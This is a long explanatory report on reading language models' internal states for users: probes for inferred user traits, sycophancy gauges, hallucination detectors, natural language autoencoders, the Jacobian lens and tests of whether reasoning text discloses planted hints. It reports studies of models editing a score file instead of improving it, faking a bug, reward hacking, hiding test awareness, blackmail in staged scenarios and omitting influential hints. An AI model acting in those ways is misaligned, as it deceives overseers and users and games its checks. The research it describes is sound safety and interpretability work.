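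Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on the last token of the user's message, without the added sentence. The activation there has to support whatever the user asked for, whether clothing advice or a travel plan. The researchers suspect that this variety explains why the control probes steer better. To test steering, they asked the model 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered its answers towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then tried to match each reply to its group. For gender, it succeeded on 28 of the 30 questions when the model was steered with the control probes and on 24 with the reading probes. The control probes were slightly worse at reading, so TalkTuner uses both sets.

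In TalkTuner, a user who sees a wrong guess can click an arrow beside it. The software then adds the control probe's direction, with a strength of 8, to the activations in layers 20 to 29 for every token of the reply. The conversation stays the same, but the chatbot answers as it would answer someone in the chosen group.

Users could also type the correction, but that does not always work. In an experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users stated their gender and then asked about hobbies or drinks that people associate with another gender. In all three models, the activations drifted towards the stereotype despite the user's statement. Steering with the probe's weights moved them back towards the stated gender. A correction made with a button may therefore last longer than one typed many messages earlier.

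Steering also has side effects. When Chen and colleagues asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socio-economic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who corrects one guess could therefore get a false answer, and the gauge would not show that it was false. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the model represents each attribute independently. If "older" and "wealthier" overlap in the activations, a user who corrects her age will also change the model's estimate of her income.

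### Directions for traits

TalkTuner's probes measure the user model. A group at the MIT Media Lab has used trait directions to measure the system model, for instance how sycophantic the chatbot is about to be. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a first version for people who design their own chatbots. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) extends it to whole conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covers six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, roboticness and sophistication.

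For each trait, Claude wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions. In one pair for empathy, the first prompt calls for "compassion and genuine care" and the second for detachment and a focus on facts. One question is how the chatbot would support a close friend who has just lost their job. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, which gave 400 responses, while the software stored its activations. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each response from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the trait. The researchers threw out refusals, responses to the empathetic prompts that scored under 50, and responses to the cold prompts that scored over 50.

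They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each remaining response, then over all the responses in each group. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get the trait direction, v. Subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as the topic of losing a job, but keeps everything that separates them. If the empathetic responses tend to be longer, for example, some of v may reflect length.

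The method depends on the model misbehaving when asked. Llama often refused to be toxic, which left too few examples, and the judge misclassified some of the subtler responses. For toxicity and sycophancy, the researchers had to generate five responses to each combination of prompt and question and use a stronger judge.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to three larger open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and found a direction by subtracting the average of the role activations from the activation of the model's ordinary assistant character. When steered slightly away from the assistant end of this direction, the models took on other identities more readily. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. These effects are better evidence than a probe's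 accuracy that the direction is related to behaviour. The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, which changes the activations only when they leave their normal range along the direction. This method could keep a chatbot in character without anyone adjusting the steering by hand.

### From a direction to a gauge

Karny and colleagues compute the trait score from the activation a of the last token in the user's message, just before the reply begins:

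s = (a·v)/‖v‖²

The numerator is the dot product, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. As an invented example, suppose activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and average (3, 1, 2) for sycophantic responses and (1, 1, 1) for honest ones. The trait direction is the difference, v = (2, 0, 1). If the current activation is a = (1, 3, 2), the dot product is 1×2 + 3×0 + 2×1 = 4, and ‖v‖² is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The score is 4/5, or 0.8. The 3 in the middle of a has no effect, because the two averages are the same in that position.

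Dividing by ‖v‖² scales the score so that the gap between the two averages is exactly 1 for any trait. Here, the sycophantic average scores 8/5 = 1.6 and the honest average scores 3/5 = 0.6. The 2025 version divides by the length of v twice, which gives the same result.

Users would struggle to interpret a score of 0.8, so the researchers rescale it. They had Claude write system prompts and user messages that push each trait to its extremes, and simulated twelve-turn conversations in ten random orders. The highest and lowest scores from these conversations became the ends of the scale. The software divides a positive score by the maximum and a negative one by the minimum, and caps the result at 1. If the maximum for sycophancy were 2 and the minimum −0.5, a score of 0.8 would appear as 0.8/2 = 40% "sycophantic" and 0% "honest", and a score of −0.2 would appear as −0.2/−0.5 = 40% "honest".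 The two sides of the gauge therefore use different scales, and in this example 40% "sycophantic" represents a raw score four times as large as 40% "honest" does.

The gauge can also put the border between honest and sycophantic in the wrong place. In the example, a score of 0.8 is much closer to the honest average of 0.6 than to the sycophantic average of 1.6, yet the gauge shows it as sycophantic because the formula puts the border at zero. The midpoint between the two averages is 1.1. Real directions may happen to have their midpoint near zero, but the formula doesn't ensure it. The researchers' main validation would not reveal a misplaced border either. They checked whether scores rise in a straight line with the level of the trait that a prompt asks for, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect that result. A builder can avoid the problem by subtracting the midpoint from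 every score before rescaling.

The gauge uses the activation a at the last token of the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole conversation, and the gauge can update before the reply appears. But v comes from activations during replies, and a is taken before the reply starts, so the gauge shows a forecast. If a long reply becomes flattering halfway through, the gauge won't move until the user writes again. The 2025 version makes its forecast even earlier, at the last token of the system prompt, before the user has written anything. Karny and colleagues found that they needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable scores, and that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. To allow for this, they varied the length of the prompts they used for rescaling.

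Finally, the builder has to choose a layer. Karny and colleagues computed scores at every layer and kept the one whose scores best matched the prompted trait levels, which was layer 11 in the 2026 model and layer 20 in the smaller model they had used before. In TalkTuner, by contrast, the probes generally became more accurate in later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not just picking up words from the conversation. The best layer for one state or model may be a poor choice for another, so builders have to repeat the search each time.

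### What the two methods require

| | Linear probes in TalkTuner | Trait directions in the 2026 MIT interface |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 13,900 conversations for four attributes | 400 responses per trait, and 2,000 each for toxicity and sycophancy |
| Finding the list of numbers | Train a classifier for every subcategory and layer | Average and subtract |
| Extra work for each reading | The model processes a short added sentence for each attribute | One dot product per trait |
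| Meaning of "40%" | The probe's estimate of the chance that the user belongs to the group | Two fifths of the way from zero to the highest simulated score |
| Access | The model's activations | The model's activations |

Karny and colleagues point out that trait directions need less data than probes and no training. But the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on between 442 and 1,282 introductions per attribute, and such classifiers are quick to fit. Most of the work in either method is producing good examples and checking them. Once the probe or direction exists, a reading takes a few thousand multiplications, negligible beside the billions the model performs for each token.

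The difference in percentages matters more in practice. If (2, 0, 1) were a probe's weights, the activation in the example would give σ(4), or 98%, whereas its trait score was 40%. A dashboard that shows a probe's reading next to a trait score should not present both as the same kind of percentage.

The choice between a probe and a trait direction depends on what examples the builder can produce. A trait direction needs a model that shows the trait when told to. Hallucination, in which a model makes up false information, is harder to prompt for than empathy, because a model told to be truthful can still get a date wrong. In the 2025 interface, hallucination had the weakest validation result of the eight traits. Researchers who want to warn users about false statements have mostly trained probes on text that someone has checked for accuracy.

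### Flagging false statements as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that marks suspect words while the answer is still appearing. They had open-weight models write long answers about medicine, law, history and other subjects, full of names, dates and citations. Claude then used web search to check each of these and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 labelled samples. The formula is nearly the same as TalkTuner's, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation for the current token, w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant that shifts the result. The probe scores every token, and a display could highlight the words with high scores.

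A false phrase may contain only one false token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a false phrase and low scores to all tokens in a true one. They also built a version that adds small trainable parts to the model itself. This version catches more errors but, unlike the plain probe, can change the model's answers.

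A false date is easier to catch than a false relationship. An answer that credits a real scientist with someone else's real discovery contains no invented name to highlight. Obeso and colleagues do not consider the method reliable enough for general use. They tested having a model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold, and could reduce errors meaningfully only by losing about half of the correct answers. Highlighting is less drastic, since the user can still read the answer and look up the marked name.

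In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used two probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The first found phrases that made a factual claim, and the second estimated the chance that the claim was made up. When the estimate was high, the software prompted the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. The researchers also trained the model to do this well, using probes to grade each attempt at about a ninetieth of the cost of using a larger model with web search. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model becoming more accurate.

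A model trained on a probe's readings may learn to produce the readings that earn a reward instead of telling the truth. Prasad and colleagues took the readings from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn a reward just by changing its own activations. The model in training might still find wordings that produce misleading readings in the frozen copy.

Reasoning text needs a different kind of warning, because an early mistake can make later steps wrong even when they look sound. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat each sentence as a step and compute two scores after it. One estimates whether the step introduced something false or unsupported, and the other estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. The second would suit a gauge better, because the first can rise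 and fall sharply from one sentence to the next.

Some probes give a single verdict on the whole answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) covers readings taken before the model starts its answer and after it finishes. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) compares the activations of neighbouring layers as the model produces each token, and combines the differences into scores for each step and for the full answer. An early verdict could prompt the software to run a search before answering, but it can't show the user which name to doubt.

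A simpler alternative is to look at the probabilities the model gives to its own words, on the theory that they are lower when it makes something up. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that such measures beat probes in every model tested above 410 million weights. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better on long answers, but one of the simple measures slightly beat the plain probe on short trivia answers from the smaller Llama model. For short factual questions, a builder should therefore try the simple measure first. The probe still has the advantage of giving a reading before the model has written anything.

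*Detection Without Correction* also tried to repair the errors by steering along the probe's direction, but this did not produce factual answers in any of the seven models, probably because steering can only use what a model already contains. It can make a model write for an older reader, but it cannot supply a date the model never learned. A dashboard could reasonably include a button to correct the model's estimate of the user's age, but a button marked "more truthful" would mislead users, since steering did not produce factual answers in these tests.

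### Why users of closed models depend on the provider

People who run an open-weight model can record its activations with ready-made software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a program that many developers use to run such models. The plug-in saves the activations at a chosen layer while the model serves users, and can pass them to a hallucination probe before the model writes the first word of its answer. Researchers without the necessary hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or its European counterpart, which provide free access to the activations of widely used open-weight models.

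Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't run a probe on these models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider makes its internal states available. Some providers return the probabilities of the words the model chose, which is enough for a simple confidence measure but not for a probe. Paying for more access doesn't necessarily help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still counts a model as closed when customers can fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) through an API. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers.

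Users also cannot borrow a probe from an open model. The numbers in θ or v refer to positions in one model's activations and have no meaning in a model with different weights. For the same reason, the provider has to retest its probes, and perhaps rebuild them, whenever it changes the model. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers have not always announced such changes. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a gauge is still as accurate as it was when last tested.

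False statements can be partly detected without access to the internal state of the model that wrote them. Obeso and colleagues fed text by one model into another and found that the second model's probe detected made-up names nearly as well as it did in that model's own text. Someone could therefore paste an answer from a closed chatbot into an open model and highlight the doubtful parts. This requires an extra run, and works less well when the text comes from a larger model, which may have learned facts that the smaller one hasn't. The highlights also show only how the open model responds to the text, not what the closed one computed. That hardly matters for checking a citation, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether the closed chatbot has classified its user as a teenager, because the open model would make its own classification.

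For most readings, the provider of a closed model has to build the probe, run it and decide what users see. Karny and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could quietly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer. A user who saw a low reading could not tell whether the model produced it or the provider had lowered it.

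## Translating activations into words

A probe measures only what its builder chose to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Gauges for age, gender, education and socio-economic status, like TalkTuner's, would not have shown why. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason with a method that describes activations in English. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. It seemed to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers later found the likely cause in the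 training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not.

A user would surely want to know about an assumption like this, and nobody would have built a gauge for it in advance.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder starts from three copies of the same model. The first copy never changes and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be further from the original.

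The rebuilding error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 2) and the reconstructor produces (2, 1, 2), so the error is 1² = 1. If the average activation is (1, 1, 1), a reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the average would have an error of 2² + 0² + 1² = 5. The description therefore accounts for 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of this activation's squared difference from the average. The fraction of variance explained is the same figure computed from the average errors over many activations.

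The reconstructor and the verbalizer are both trained to reduce the error. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% after the full training. To check for a private code, they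 paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so most of the information it used was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best of these descriptions still leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the model may have guessed the user's age even if the description doesn't mention it.

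### What the descriptions revealed

The researchers tested the method on three Claude models, using five tasks in which they knew some of what the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that someone could infer from the conversation.

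This last finding suggests that the method could already serve as a display of the user model, but the verbalizer may add guesses of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that could read the whole conversation would probably do well on all five tasks. The verbalizer is also a language model, and although seeing only one activation limits what it can infer, it can still make some inferences. If the activation contains "dress" and nothing about gender, the verbalizer might add that the user is probably a woman. The display would then attribute the verbalizer's guess to the chatbot.

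Researchers can test whether the chatbot uses what a description mentions by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half of the attempts worked cleanly.

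Steering with a text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, without naming any number. When they steered the model with the edited descriptions, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using, although the behaviour was brittle and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

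They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognized a test without mentioning it. In one staged scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined and its reasoning text never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

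To measure how often this happens, the researchers had the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation, and counted the conversation if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that 16% of conversations counted in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion there. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards recognizing a test and fell when they steered it away.

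These results are good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something the model doesn't write. But the percentages depend on the counting rule. With 50 chances per conversation, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of conversations. The rule can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model's suspicion appeared more often in its own writing than in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the figures only for comparisons, so a gauge reading "20% suspicious" would mislead users.

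### Invented details and the cost of a description

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the conversation. The researchers had another Claude model extract every checkable claim from the descriptions and compare it with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text did not include. Further training did not make false claims less common.

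True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, which gives readers a clue about which claims to trust. Deleting a true claim also tended to make the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this test was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these results concern claims that anyone can check against the text, which isn't possible for a claim that the model suspected it was being tested.

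The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods. A user with one conversation and a few seconds can't do this. A fluent sentence about what the chatbot "thinks" is also likely to seem more trustworthy than a needle on a dial, even though it is easier to get wrong.

Software could do some of the checking by showing only claims that recur across, say, ten neighbouring tokens. But the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so generating descriptions for ten tokens would take about 5,000, nearly 20 times as many as a 200-word reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computing power. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics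 processors.

Users might prefer to ask about an activation directly, for instance to learn what age the model has inferred for them. The researchers retrained some verbalizers to answer such questions, but simple rewording could shift the scores by ten points, and some answers were confident but made up. One answer about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. A question also gives the system a hint it can use to guess, much as the unfinished sentence about age does in TalkTuner.

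Anyone can try the method on Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the post introducing the demo, Lin and Chanin (2026) highlighted the term "confabulation" and asked readers to contribute reliable tests that are hard to game. A demo like this suits curious people who know that the text may be wrong. For an everyday chatbot, the descriptions would be more useful to the company than to its users. The company could read them across many conversations to discover which assumptions its model tends to make, then build and test a probe that takes little compute for each assumption worth showing.

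### Words the model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes Anthropic's second method, the Jacobian lens. It lists single words that an activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, whether or not the model ever says them. It takes far less compute to run than the first method.

Imagine changing one number in an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words a little more likely, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. In any one conversation, it reflects both what the activation generally leads the model to say and what that conversation happens to call for. To isolate the general part, the researchers averaged the table over a thousand texts:

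J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

Here h_t is the activation at the chosen layer for token t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one, and E stands for the average. Multiplying an activation by J converts it into the form that the last layer uses. The model's final step then scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens make up the list. Apart from some rescaling, each score is the dot product of the activation and a fixed vector for that token. The lens therefore works much like a set of probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, but it doesn't require labelled examples.

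The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers' lists, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, the answer changed to 6. In 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The words on these lists are therefore often part of how the model reaches its answer.

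In one conversation, the user reported taking Tylenol and said the pain was gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, the list contained "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. A display could have shown the warning before the chatbot began its reply. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of Sonnet 4.5's turn when it played a character or drifted from its usual behaviour, but not when it answered as Claude. An indicator linked to those two words would come close to the fact-or-fiction gauge that Viégas and Wattenberg imagined. But the experiment covered role play, and doesn't show that the indicator would turn on when the model makes up a date.

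The lens can also detect misconduct. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared on the lens's list as the model typed the false values. A user who saw that word would have had good reason to check the file.

### How a word list can mislead

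A word on the list doesn't show what it refers to. "Angry" could describe the user, a character in a story or the tone of the planned reply. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with no sign of how they relate. The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words. Even the researchers can't make sense of some lists.

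The list may also contain words that are not in the conversation. After the model read only the word "shark", its list included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A user might think the chatbot had misread the question, when the list only reflected a general topic.

Even a correct word may not affect the reply. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task. They then swapped it for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The list looked much the same in each case, so a user could not have used it to tell whether the word affected the answer.

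The list can also omit a word for information the model is using. To continue a text with lines of even length, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. It did this, but numbers appeared on the list only when someone asked for the count. The researchers suspect that well-practised misbehaviour could go undetected by the lens in the same way. The absence of "manipulation" from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model is being honest.

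Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the findings with their own theory of consciousness. According to this theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace", from which many parts of the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words their lens finds play a similar role, because the model can report them, reason with them and use them for many tasks.

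Dehaene and Naccache consider the work a landmark but list several differences between the model and people. In people, information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. The first draft of the work had not shown this in the model, but later experiments with ambiguous inputs found something similar. The lens also picks out about 25 active words at a time, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They suspect that many of the words are facets of one idea. A later experiment supports this, because when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once. They add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events, and that its processing runs through the layers in one direction rather than in loops.

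In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors who study AI consciousness are not convinced that the model has a global workspace in the usual sense, because nobody has shown that it contains separate specialist modules for a workspace to connect. They are also very uncertain whether language models have any experiences. A display should therefore not call the list "conscious thoughts". The word "panic", for example, appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to fake one. A display should present such words carefully, because they are words the model is disposed to say and a user could easily take them for reports of feelings.

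Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the most practical review. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. His team reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but some effects were weaker and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or the model was less capable. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He thinks it is good for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

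Nanda also questions an experiment that put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged blackmail scenario. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the components for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They concluded that recognizing the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda replies that the removal may simply have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which would change everything it wrote afterwards.

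His team's most interesting finding for designing a display came from Qwen's large Chinese vocabulary, which has single tokens for some whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when a sentence was ambiguous, as in a pun or crossword clue. When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it missed more of the jokes. This preliminary result suggests a modest but useful signal. A chatbot could tell the user that it may have misunderstood the question, so the user could rephrase it.

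The lens takes little enough compute for live use, since each reading needs one matrix multiplication per layer. Nanda's team built their version with only 25 short texts. But a raw list of words would confuse most people. A company would do better to choose a few words with a clear meaning for users, such as "dangerous" or "fictional", measure how often each gives a false alarm, and show a plain message when one scores high.

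### Features and graphs

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A layperson could see a short list of concepts with their strengths, and the names could be phrases instead of single words. But the dictionary has gaps, and a bad name makes a reading wrong even when the feature itself is sound.

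Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game to compare these features with the descriptions from natural language autoencoders. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. The features revealed individual habits, including the chocolate, but not the motive. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3% without them.

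An attribution graph shows which features led to an answer. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a calculation whose result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that an "ends in 91" feature had outweighed an "ends in 92" feature. Most users could not read such a graph, but an expert could summarize it in a sentence they would want to see: "This answer does not come from the calculator." Producing such a sentence reliably for every reply would be much harder than explaining one case afterwards.

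### A model built to be readable

The company Guide Labs tries to avoid the translation problem by building a model that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated March 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, argues that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs designed its language model, Steerling-8B, to let people discover the concepts it uses, steer it while it runs, and trace its output to its training data.

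In June 2026 the company made an instruction-tuned version available by invitation through Clarity, a platform that Plant and Guo (2026) describe in *Introducing Clarity* as a research preview. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, it shows users which part of their prompt is responsible for the output.

Making a model readable may make it less capable. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes training two types of model across a thousandfold range of computing power. It found that capability and interpretability both improved with scale when the design was right, and that larger models separated concepts more cleanly. This is encouraging, but Steerling-8B is a small model, and the company compares it with others of similar size. People who need the abilities of the leading chatbots can't get this kind of transparency by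 switching to it.

Clarity links the prompt to the output, which is easier to use than a list of concepts. If a user asks what to wear to a formal dinner and the display highlights "dress" in her question, she can see which word shaped the advice, though not whether the model has inferred that she is a woman. She can check the word's effect by removing it and asking again.

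## Relying on what the model writes about itself

Probes, trait directions and activation descriptions all require access to the model's activations, but text is much easier to obtain. A company can show users the model's reasoning text, and users can ask a chatbot what it has assumed about them or why it gave a piece of advice. But either kind of text may leave out what determined the answer.

### Planting a hint

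Nobody can compare a model's written reasoning with the billions of multiplications behind it, so researchers add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, check whether the answer changes, and then look for the cue in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early experiments with this method, in which models followed cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert but didn't mention them in their reasoning. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer would change. The effect varied a great deal from task to task, so a model may depend on its written steps for one problem and hardly at all for another.

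In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so users can't take length as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. In the same study, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

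Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints; the sixth only changed the order of the choices. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it.

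By this measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint and the method of counting. The last column gives the results of a second method, which counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

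| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

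The two hints at the top are the most like ordinary conversation. Users often mention what their doctor thinks or what the chatbot told them last week, and reasoning text is most likely to leave out these influences. The professor's row suggests a further problem, because the reasoning nearly always mentioned him but, according to Claude, relied on him only about half the time. If the model writes that it has noted the professor's opinion and will now work out the answer independently, a user might believe it.

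These percentages can differ widely between tests of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the tests. A company that advertised its reasoning text as "75% faithful" would therefore give users very little information.

A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that an answer to a multiple-choice question can be too short to explain how the model reached it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses most of the admissions.

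Most people who use closed models rely on what the model writes about itself. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test in which medical questions came with a hint about the answer. When the hint was wrong, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted answer in 74–85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. If a patient tells a chatbot what a friend thinks is wrong with her, the chatbot could repeat the friend's guess and give a medical justification for it.

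### What reasoning text is still good for

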